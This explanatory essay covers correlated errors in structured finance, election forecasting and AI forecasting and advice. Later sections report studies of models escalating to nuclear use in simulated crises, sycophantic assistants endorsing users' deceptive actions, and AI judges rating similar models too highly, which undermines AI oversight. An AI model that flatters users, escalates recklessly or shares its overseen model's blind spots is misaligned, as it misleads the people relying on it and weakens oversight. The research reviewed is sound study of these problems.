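Mortgage finance relied on a shared assumption about how often borrowers would default together. Banks pooled loans or bonds and sold claims on the pool, called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds that each promise $1 and have a 10% chance of paying nothing. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do.

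If the two bonds in the pool default independently, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing, although both bonds are risky. If their defaults have correlation ρ, the chance that both default is p² + ρp(1−p), where p is each bond's chance of default.

| Default correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
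| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The expected loss on the pool is 20 cents in every row. Correlation only moves loss from the junior tranche to the senior one, just as it left the faction's expected number of right decisions at 55 while making very bad totals more likely. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the senior tranche's risk.

To estimate how likely any given number of loans in a large pool were to default together, most analysts used a formula called the Gaussian copula. It can be pictured as giving each borrower a score drawn from a bell curve. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off. If each borrower has a 5% chance of default, the cut-off is set so that 5% of scores fall below it. Part of each score is shared by all borrowers and the rest is specific to that borrower. The correlation between scores determines the size of the shared part.

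If that correlation is 0.3, about 2.5% of borrowers default when the common part is at its average, and about 26% default when it is two standard deviations below average. The rate over all possible cases is still 5%, so default rates in ordinary years would be below average and give little hint of the bad case. The user also has to supply the correlation, which the formula does not estimate.

Coval and colleagues used a version of this method to test the effect of errors in the inputs. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years and worth half its face value if it defaulted. They set the default correlation at 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. The junior tranche of each pool took the first 6% of losses, the middle, or mezzanine, tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche took the rest. Since each default cost the pool 0.5%,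 the mezzanine tranche started to lose money at the 13th default and was worthless by the 24th. The mezzanine tranche earned the lowest investment-grade rating, and the senior tranche, which made up 88% of the pool, earned AAA.

They then put the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way. The first kind of pool is usually called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), so bankers call the second a CDO-squared. The new mezzanine tranche was also rated AAA, although the tranches in the pool had barely qualified as investment grade.

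Errors in the assumed risks affected the two kinds of AAA security very differently. When Coval and colleagues raised the chance of default from 5% to 10%, the original senior tranche lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff, though its rating fell to the A range. The AAA mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared lost 50% of its expected payoff from the same change, and 25% when they raised the correlation within pools from 0.2 to 0.6.

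Doubling the default rate reduced the expected payoff of an original mezzanine tranche by about 8%. The second pool consisted of 40 such tranches, so its average loss was also about 8%, more than the 6% that its own junior tranche could absorb. The next tranche up had been safe as long as only one or two of the 40 failed, but it now faced losses in an ordinary outcome. The top tranche kept its AAA rating at a default rate of 10% but fell to the B range, well below investment grade, at 12.5%.

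The simulation assumes that the 40 pools are independent of one another, which leaves out one of the worst possibilities. If all 40 fared identically, the second round of tranches would fail nearly as often as the original mezzanine tranches, about 2% of the time in the baseline case, instead of almost never.

Many mortgage pools held risky American loans from the same regions and years, so a general fall in house prices could hurt all of them. Large-scale lending to risky borrowers was also recent, which left little history for estimating defaults. According to Coval and colleagues, the share of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built from other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. In 2007 the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans, including 14% of those initially rated AAA. By August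 2008 an index of mortgage securities originally rated BBB had fallen from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents.

Coval and colleagues also argue that investors in senior tranches were paid too little for the risk. One borrower's illness or divorce hardly matters in a large pool, but a recession hurts many borrowers at once. Senior tranches therefore tended to fail in the worst economic conditions, when investors could least afford the loss, so they should have paid a higher yield than ordinary bonds with the same rating.

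### Whether anyone believed the formula

Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who had interviewed LTCM's partners, and Taylor Spears interviewed the quantitative analysts who built and used these models. Their findings were stranger than the popular account, in which bankers trusted the formula blindly. Salmon (2009) wrote in the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster* that the formula was making people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limitations.

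MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, give most weight to interviews from before the crisis, because hindsight could not have influenced them. Of the eight analysts they interviewed then, five gave an opinion of the formula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. One critic, who had developed a rival model, joked that listing his objections might use up the interview tape. The fifth, a young hedge fund analyst, partly defended the formula but agreed that it tended to underestimate extreme events.

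Their main complaint, which anyone could check, was that the model required different correlations for different tranches of the same pool of loans, when a pool should have only one. To reproduce market prices, analysts always had to assume a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. They knew this made no sense within the model and adjusted the inputs until the prices matched.

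Analysts kept using the Gaussian copula formula because everyone else did. Traders could easily agree a price with another bank that used the same formula. Banks also credited traders on the first day of a deal with the profit expected over its whole life, which affected their bonuses. A trader whose model differed too much from the accountants' might lose that credit. Risk controllers also checked trades against their own version of the formula, so a trader with a better model could look reckless. By the later 2000s analysts had more attractive alternatives, but only one fairly small market participant seems to have adopted the one that MacKenzie and Spears describe.

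Common use also made the formula look more accurate than it was. One of its developers said in October 2006 that once it was widely used, everyone else had to use it too, because it had become a good guide to prices. Market prices partly reflected the formula, so their agreement with it was weak evidence that it was right about defaults.

The interviews covered only five analysts, who worked mainly in investment banking. The interviews don't show what was believed by the rating agencies, which used versions of the same formula, or by investors who relied on the ratings. But they do show that well-informed doubt is not enough to stop people relying on a model. Members of a faction might privately distrust their adviser and still follow it if its recommendations are the only basis on which they can quickly agree.

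### The 2016 election forecasts

American presidential elections raise the same problem as senior tranches. Nearly every state awards all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there, so a candidate who trails narrowly in several states can win only if the polls are wrong in many of them at once. Suppose such a candidate must win five states and has a 30% chance in each. The chance of winning all five is about 0.2% if the polling errors are independent and 30% if one error affects all five states alike, even though the individual state forecasts are the same.

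On the eve of the 2016 election, the website FiveThirtyEight, run by the statistician Nate Silver, gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of beating Donald Trump. The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave her over 99%. The two forecasts used largely the same polls but made different assumptions about how far the polls could be off in every state at once.

As a simplified example, suppose that the election would be tied if polls had overstated Clinton's lead by 2.2 percentage points in every state, and that errors specific to individual states roughly cancel out. Her chance of winning then depends only on the typical size of the error shared across states.

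| Standard deviation of the shared error in the lead | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 99.7% |
| 2 points | 86% |
| 3 points | 77% |
| 4 points | 71% |

Making the shared error five times as large, with the same polls, turns a forecast like Princeton's into one like FiveThirtyEight's. After the election, Wang wrote that he had underestimated the correlated error by a factor of five and that this explained why his forecast was so much more confident than others. FiveThirtyEight's forecast also differed in allowing for the unusually large number of undecided voters.

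More polls would not have settled the disagreement, because they reduce only the error due to chance. Forecasters have to estimate the size of the shared error from past elections, and there are few of them.

Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by less than one point each, although polling averages had shown Clinton ahead in all three. A review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, found that the national polls had been accurate by historical standards, but the state polls had underestimated Trump. Many voters who decided late chose him. Many state polls had interviewed too many university graduates, who leaned towards Clinton, and had not adjusted for it. Education was an omitted variable of the kind that made the faction's adviser misjudge forty votes at once. Omitting it had mattered less in earlier elections, when education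 divided the parties less.

A Trump victory was at least 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Princeton's. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who had thought them equally credible before the election should have been about 97% confident in FiveThirtyEight's afterwards. But the result can't show that FiveThirtyEight was right to give Clinton a 71% chance, because a 50% forecast would have fitted the result better.

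### The polls of 2020 and 2024

After 2016 many more pollsters adjusted their samples for education, but the polls did worse in 2020. The same association found that they had overstated Joe Biden's lead over Trump by about four points, both nationally and in the states, and that the national error was the largest in 40 years. It ruled out late decisions by voters and the failure to adjust for education as the main causes. It suspected that Trump's supporters were less willing to answer polls, even compared with other voters of the same party and education, but it could not prove this without knowing the views of people who had refused to answer.

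Forecasters who favoured Biden in 2020 still looked right, because his lead in the polls was about twice the size of the polling error. In 2016, a smaller national error made nearly all forecasters look wrong. Naming the winner is therefore a poor test of how much error a forecast's inputs share.

The error was smaller in 2024. The final national averages put Kamala Harris level with Trump or about a point ahead, and he won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. But the state averages underestimated him in all seven main swing states, and he won every one. If the errors in those states had been independent and equally likely to favour either side, the chance of underestimating him in all seven would have been less than 1%.

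Polls underestimated Trump in three elections, but this does not establish a fixed bias that forecasters could correct by adding a few points to his side next time. If the direction of each election's error were a coin toss, all three would match a quarter of the time. Polls did considerably better in the congressional elections of 2018 and 2022, when he was not on the ballot, which makes a persistent cause connected with him more plausible. But pollsters also keep changing their methods. Many adjusted their 2024 samples by how people said they had voted in 2020, which may already have removed part of the old error, so a forecaster who corrected for it again could err in the other direction.

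## Whether AI forecasters err in a consistent direction

Three elections are too few to show whether polls have a lasting bias, but AI forecasters have answered thousands of questions whose outcomes are now known, so any consistent direction in their errors should be easier to detect. Any such bias also matters more as the forecasters improve, because a faction will not rely much on an adviser that is often visibly wrong.

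### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Metaculus is a website where people and programs estimate the probability of future events. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won its seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The cup may not attract the best human forecasters, and it covers only four months, so it does not test forecasts over several years.

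The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points and projected that AI would catch up in November. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The data therefore cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show it either.

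Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, but its objection in *Not So Fast* is sound. The human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts on different questions. The institute agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and has planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

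Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the entrants see the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than the price they were shown. None had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A faction trying to predict whether a regional boss will change sides has no such price to start from.

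People stayed ahead of AI for longer in Metaculus's own comparisons. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals still led individual bots in May 2026. Together, the results suggest that the best AI systems are now close to the best people on short-range questions with clear answers, which is good enough for customers to rely on them. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds already buy AI forecasts, and that the British start-up Mantic has worked for the British government.

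Political advice usually requires a conditional forecast, such as whether a coalition will survive if the government raises taxes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

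Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If only secure coalitions raise taxes, most coalitions that raise them will survive, but this doesn't show that a weak coalition could safely raise them. A faction deciding whether to raise taxes needs to know what the increase would cause. An AI system could try to work this out by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

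### A tilt towards "yes"

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro measured the direction of AI forecasting errors. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions settled between 2019 and 2025. The models received each question and its background but could not search for news, and the prompt told them to reply with only a number.

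Spiro subtracted the outcome from each forecast. A positive average means that the model gave "yes" too high a probability.

| Forecaster | Average signed error | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.118 | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.071 | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.140 | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Metaculus crowd | not reported | 0.084 | 0.100 |

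All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A faction that took such forecasts at face value would prepare for too many rebellions and resignations. But this bias accounts for only a small part of the models' error. The Brier score equals the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. That squared average is about 0.02 for Gemini, or 11% of its score, and makes up 8% of GPT-4o's score and 3% of Claude's. Subtracting a constant from every forecast would still leave all three much less accurate than the crowd.

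The models may overrate change, since Metaculus questions often ask whether something notable will happen, and it often doesn't. They may also lean towards "yes" regardless of the question. Asking reversed versions of the same questions, such as whether a government will survive instead of whether it will fall, would help to separate these two explanations, but Spiro's study does not include this test.

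Developers can partly correct a consistent bias once they have a record of past forecasts and outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that adjusting Metaculus bots' probabilities with a standard recalibration formula improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

### How much of the models' agreement is luck

The models also tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77 (0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini). Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and estimates that they are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The formula for the effective number gives 1.2.

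Some of these shared errors may come from events that surprised everyone, as with the two perfect forecasters. To see how much of the 0.77 could be due to this kind of luck, one can split each error into the model's own mistake, which is the gap between its forecast and the best available probability, and luck, which is the gap between that probability and the outcome. The crowd's Brier score includes both luck and the crowd's own mistakes, so the variance due to luck is at most roughly 0.084.

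The variance of the models' errors was between 0.156 and 0.169, of which luck could account for at most 0.084. If the models shared only luck, their errors would have a correlation of at most about 0.5 (0.084 divided by about 0.163). The observed correlation was 0.77, so the models probably shared real mistakes too. Subtracting 0.084 from both the variances and the covariances leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes. If luck accounted for less than 0.084, this correlation was higher.

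Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between individual people's errors. This probably exaggerates the difference, because people answering these 568 questions would share the same luck. If luck was close to the ceiling, individuals whose errors had a correlation of only 0.3 would need an error variance of about 0.28, which is worse than always answering 50%.

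The bound of 0.5 depends on when the crowd made its forecasts, which Spiro does not state. If he used forecasts from shortly before each question was settled, the crowd knew things that no forecaster could have known earlier. Luck could then exceed 0.084 for earlier forecasts, and a figure of 0.12 would explain a correlation of about 0.74, nearly all of what he observed. The models also lacked the news that the crowd could read, and forecasters without news will make many of the same mistakes even if they reason differently.

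Leakage is a further problem. The models could have learned the outcomes of some questions during training, since Spiro tested models from 2025 or shortly before on questions from as early as 2019. Luck has little effect on a model's error when the model has memorized the outcome, so shared luck would then explain less of the correlation. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Without those questions the average correlation was 0.78, and by the same calculation luck could explain at most 0.4 to 0.5. But his filter also removes questions that were merely easy, and keeps those that only one or two models had memorized. Telling a model to ignore what it had learned would not have solved this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to forecast as if they had not learned the answer.

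The study is also a poor guide to the size of the problem today. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the strongest forecasting systems of 2026 search repeatedly and combine several models. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one such system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search. Newer systems may share fewer mistakes because they have more information, or they may share new ones because they retrieve the same misleading articles.

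### Whether human forecasters followed the models

If human forecasters copied the models, the models' tilt would become part of the crowd's forecasts too. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, comparing the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd's later forecasts and the models' answers also both tended to be closer to the truth. After Spiro allowed for this, the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the models for each 10 points by which they differed, with a range from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points towards, so the effect could not be distinguished from zero.

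This is weak evidence that people ignored AI. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he found, and that an adequate test would have needed about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they may defer less than most people would. The models he used did not exist in February 2023, when forecasters could have consulted only early versions of ChatGPT. Those versions may have given quite different answers.

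### Errors by topic

Spiro also sorted some of the questions by topic and averaged the three models' signed errors.

| Topic | Questions | Models | Crowd, questions settled before November 2022 | Crowd, later questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 31 | +0.079 | +0.001 | +0.017 |
| Geopolitics | 109 | +0.074 | +0.068 | −0.065 |
| Health | 40 | +0.121 | −0.016 | +0.168 |
| Society | 46 | +0.167 | +0.133 | +0.027 |
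| Technology | 24 | +0.249 | +0.250 | −0.081 |

The models' error on technology was more than three times their error on geopolitics. But there were only 24 technology questions, and errors on single questions are large, so chance alone could easily produce differences of this size. A rough calculation from these figures gives a correlation of about 0.01 between the models' errors on two questions from the same topic. A correlation that small would still matter over a long series, as it did for the 55% adviser. The topics are also very broad, and a narrower class, such as questions about whether a party leader will resign, could have a much higher correlation that would not show up in these averages.

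Before November 2022, the crowd's errors followed almost the same pattern across topics as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. This is plausible, but both sets of errors were also measured against the same outcomes. If fewer technological events happened than anyone could have expected, both the crowd's and the models' forecasts on technology would look too high. The correlation later fell to −0.28, but that figure is based on only 60 questions, and the change was not statistically significant.

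Forecasts about AI have erred in the opposite direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts regard these misses as "one big correlated failure", because they all depend on how fast AI improves, and expect later forecasts to be more accurate. Others suspect that the forecasters' usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly when a field is speeding up. A faction that corrected its adviser's technology forecasts downwards because of Spiro's table would have made its forecasts of AI progress worse.

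Astral Codex Ten asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute whether telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid AI progress would help. They said the forecaster just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies. A faction that stress-tests its adviser could run into the same problem.

Some errors recur in particular situations whatever the topic. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving models recent news made their forecasts more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others. The failures included giving too much weight to rumours and recent events, and losing track of what a term in the question meant. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes bots that repeatedly mistook open questions for settled ones and submitted near-certain answers. The bots' developers could fix this with an explicit check because the questions soon resolved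 and exposed the mistake.

AI forecasters may also be weaker when the relevant facts are not written down. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes the company's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster thinks AI systems have worse judgment than people because they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living, but that their research speed largely makes up for it. If that is right, an AI adviser may do better on public contests than on quarrels inside a party, where much of the evidence is in private conversations.

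Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, asked four freely available models about 4,974 questions for which a market, a crowd or a statistical method had already given a forecast. The best model alone had a Brier score 25% higher (worse) than the existing forecasts, once those were adjusted for their own past errors. But a method that corrected the models' errors by type of question improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%. It learned from past results how much weight to give each model for each source of questions. The weight could be negative, which moved the combined forecast away from the model's answer. The models' corrections were larger where few people had traded or made forecasts.

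This method makes no correction until it has 150 settled questions. It gives a single source's record as much weight as the overall record only after 50 settled questions from that source. A faction that makes 100 decisions over several years would not reach the first threshold.

AI and human forecasters also disagree about American democracy, and it is not yet clear who is wrong. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports surveys in which political scientists rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July. Human forecasters on Metaculus expected the rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while the AI forecasters Mantic and FutureSearch were more optimistic and each expected 56. But AI forecasters were more pessimistic about the 2026 midterm elections, and more likely to predict that at least two losing candidates in close races for governor or senator would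 refuse to concede.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June and FutureSearch between 7 and 27 July, while the Metaculus probabilities were from 11 August. The political scientists have tended to be too pessimistic, and Bright Line Watch corrects for this before comparing their forecasts with others. It can do so because it has surveyed them many times since 2017.

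### Forecasts during a war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the war that broke out between Iran and a US-Israeli alliance in February 2026, which the models could not have learned about in training. The study gave models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash only the news published before each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. The models answered 42 questions whose outcomes could be checked, along with five broad questions at every moment.

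The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politics, where the answer could depend on how to read politicians' statements. They explained, for example, how insurers could in effect close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships, even if Iran sank few of them. But Gemini gave Britain a much higher chance of joining the war directly than the other models did, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it. Britain had declined to take part in the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf.

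Some answers also conflicted with each other. On 27 February, the day before the strikes began, all the models treated an attack as likely. But when Li and colleagues asked separately whether the United States might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave that course a much higher probability than Claude did, citing reports of progress in talks at Geneva. The models answered each question in a new conversation, so the wording of a question could change which evidence they emphasised. A faction that asked only one of these questions might have prepared for the wrong outcome.

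The 42 questions all concern one war over little more than a week, so they provide far less evidence than 42 unrelated questions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much evidence as three independent questions. Li and colleagues also counted an event as not happening if it had not occurred by the time they wrote, though it might still have happened later. They rely mainly on reading the models' reasoning and do not present the exercise as a conventional benchmark. The weakness on political signals is therefore a useful lead, but they haven't established how large or lasting it is.

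### Simulated crises

A model can predict governments' actions well and still give them bad advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had five models make decisions for simulated countries. All five escalated in some form, and most did so even when the scenario began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

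Payne (2026) found that newer models lean in a similar direction. In *AI Arms and Influence*, he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 played cautiously in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

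Deadlines seem to shift such a model abruptly from one pattern of behaviour to another. A faction that had consulted it only when there was plenty of time would have seen only cautious advice, and might first see it behave differently during a crisis. A consistent refusal to give way could also make many decisions go wrong together, since the same tendency would affect a budget fight, a leadership contest and a coalition dispute.

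But a simulation has no correct answer, so these results show a consistent tendency without showing that it is an error. In some crises, standing firm is the right choice. The models were also playing against each other, so some of the escalation was a response to an opponent that was just as unlikely to back down. Nobody knows how closely a model's moves in a nuclear game match the advice it would give a political party about a tax bill.

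### Advice that agrees with the user

Forecasting contests use neutrally worded questions, so they can't reveal whether an adviser leans towards what its user already believes. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this tendency in five AI assistants. A likely cause is that developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the researchers found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

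Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven newer models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the AI more.

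These experiments concerned personal quarrels, but a political faction could easily meet the same problem. If its leader favours an early leadership vote and says so when asking a model for advice, the model is more likely to recommend one. The leader's bias then affects every decision on which the leader has revealed a preference, and the model's agreement looks like independent support. The same model might encourage two rival factions with opposite plans, so its errors, averaged over the two, could show no overall direction.

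Tiwari and colleagues found a related effect with plain numbers. When they showed the models the existing forecast before asking for their own, the benefit of combining the two forecasts fell by about half. The models' forecasts may have shifted towards the existing one and so added less information. Sibony's advice about meetings applies here too, since a faction would learn more by asking the adviser before revealing what anyone else thinks.

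### One model over a long series of decisions

No published study seems to have measured how strongly a single current model's errors are correlated across a long series of linked decisions. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests cover many questions but publish average scores, which would be the same whether the errors were scattered or clustered. Li and colleagues used linked questions, but only for a single week. The simulations involve long chains of decisions but have no correct answers, so errors can't be counted.

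To measure the correlation, researchers would need to record one model's advice on a few hundred decisions by the same group before the results were known, then check whether the errors clustered by subject, period or underlying assumption. The model would have to stay the same throughout, but developers now replace their models every few months. The researchers would also need several such groups, because one group's series of decisions may fall entirely within one regime. If an adviser's central assumption fails in one series out of ten, as in the two-regime example, a study of ten independent groups would have a 35% chance of including no such failure. Ten groups in the same country at the same time would probably share a regime, so they would provide little more evidence than one.

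## Whether a second model gives a second opinion

A faction that worries about its adviser's blind spots can get a second opinion in several ways. Asking the same model again removes errors that vary from run to run. Asking a different model may also remove the quirks of one developer's training. Giving a model different evidence can remove errors that come from a bad source. Asking a person can remove errors that all the models share, but only if the person knows something the models don't.

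### When a majority vote helps

The simplest way to combine several opinions is to follow the majority. If three independent advisers are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 57.5% of the time, and a majority of 101 such advisers is right about 84% of the time. Condorcet's theorem describes this effect. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) write in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that majority voting works only if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated.

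In 1992 Krishna Ladha worked out how much correlation a vote can tolerate. A majority of a large group is certain to be right more often than a typical member if the average correlation between the members' errors is below

[(p − 0.5)/p]²

where p is their average accuracy. The limit is 0.008 for advisers who are right 55% of the time, 0.08 at 70% and 0.20 at 90%. Weak advisers must therefore be almost perfectly independent before a vote is guaranteed to help, while strong ones can share more of their mistakes. A vote often helps above the limit too, but then the benefit depends on which questions the advisers get wrong together.

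### Asking the same model again

Suppose a faction asks a model about each of 100 decisions many times and follows the majority answer. Both models below are right on 55% of single runs, and for each model the correlation between two runs on the same decision is about 0.14.

| | Chance of being right per run, 60 of the decisions | Chance of being right per run, other 40 decisions | Right after one run | Right after a majority of many runs |
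|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 32.5% | 55 | about 60 |
| Model B | 40% | 77.5% | 55 | about 40 |

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking a majority vote finds its most common answer. Model A's most common answer is right on most decisions, so asking again helps. Model B's is wrong on most decisions, and its 55% hit rate comes partly from lucky runs, which the majority vote discards. The faction can't tell the models apart by their hit rates or by how consistently they answer, so it needs to know how each decision turned out.

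Something like this may explain why the ten copies of one model that traded on 50 questions did slightly worse as a group than a single copy. Asking a model again should help most when its answers vary a lot between runs. Hägele and colleagues found that this variation accounts for a larger share of error as models reason for longer, so asking again may help more with a long strategic analysis than with a quick question.

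Repeated runs also show when a model's answer is uncertain. If the model recommends a leadership vote in 52 runs out of 100, the faction knows not to rely heavily on the answer. But in a blind spot the model may give the same wrong answer in 95 runs out of 100, and the repetition would make the faction more confident in it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Some designers of safety-critical software have separate teams write the same program, then run all the versions at once and take a majority vote on the output, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes.

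In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

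Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as there would have been if the programs had failed independently, and eight programs failed together on two of them. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake in a hard part of the problem. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

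The experiment refuted the assumption of independence, but voting still greatly reduced failures. The published counts imply that a majority of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a typical single program. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed on about one in a million. The programmers were students working on one task, so the exact ratios would differ elsewhere.

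### Whether different models make different mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the same comparison among 349 models gave 42%, against 13% by chance.

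When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate. Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM results puts this rate at about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so a faction would gain little just by replacing its second adviser with a model from another company. Some pairs made similar errors for no known reason. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a link between them.

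Similar errors weaken the popular safeguard of having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues had strong models grade other models' answers, the judges scored weaker models too high, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of similarity that also adjusts for accuracy. It too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. If a faction's second model approves its adviser's plan, the approval is worth least where both models tend to make the same mistakes.

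When a decision has only two options, two models that are both wrong must recommend the same one, so how often they agree when wrong is not very informative. The useful measure is how often they are wrong at the same time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on more than 94.8%.

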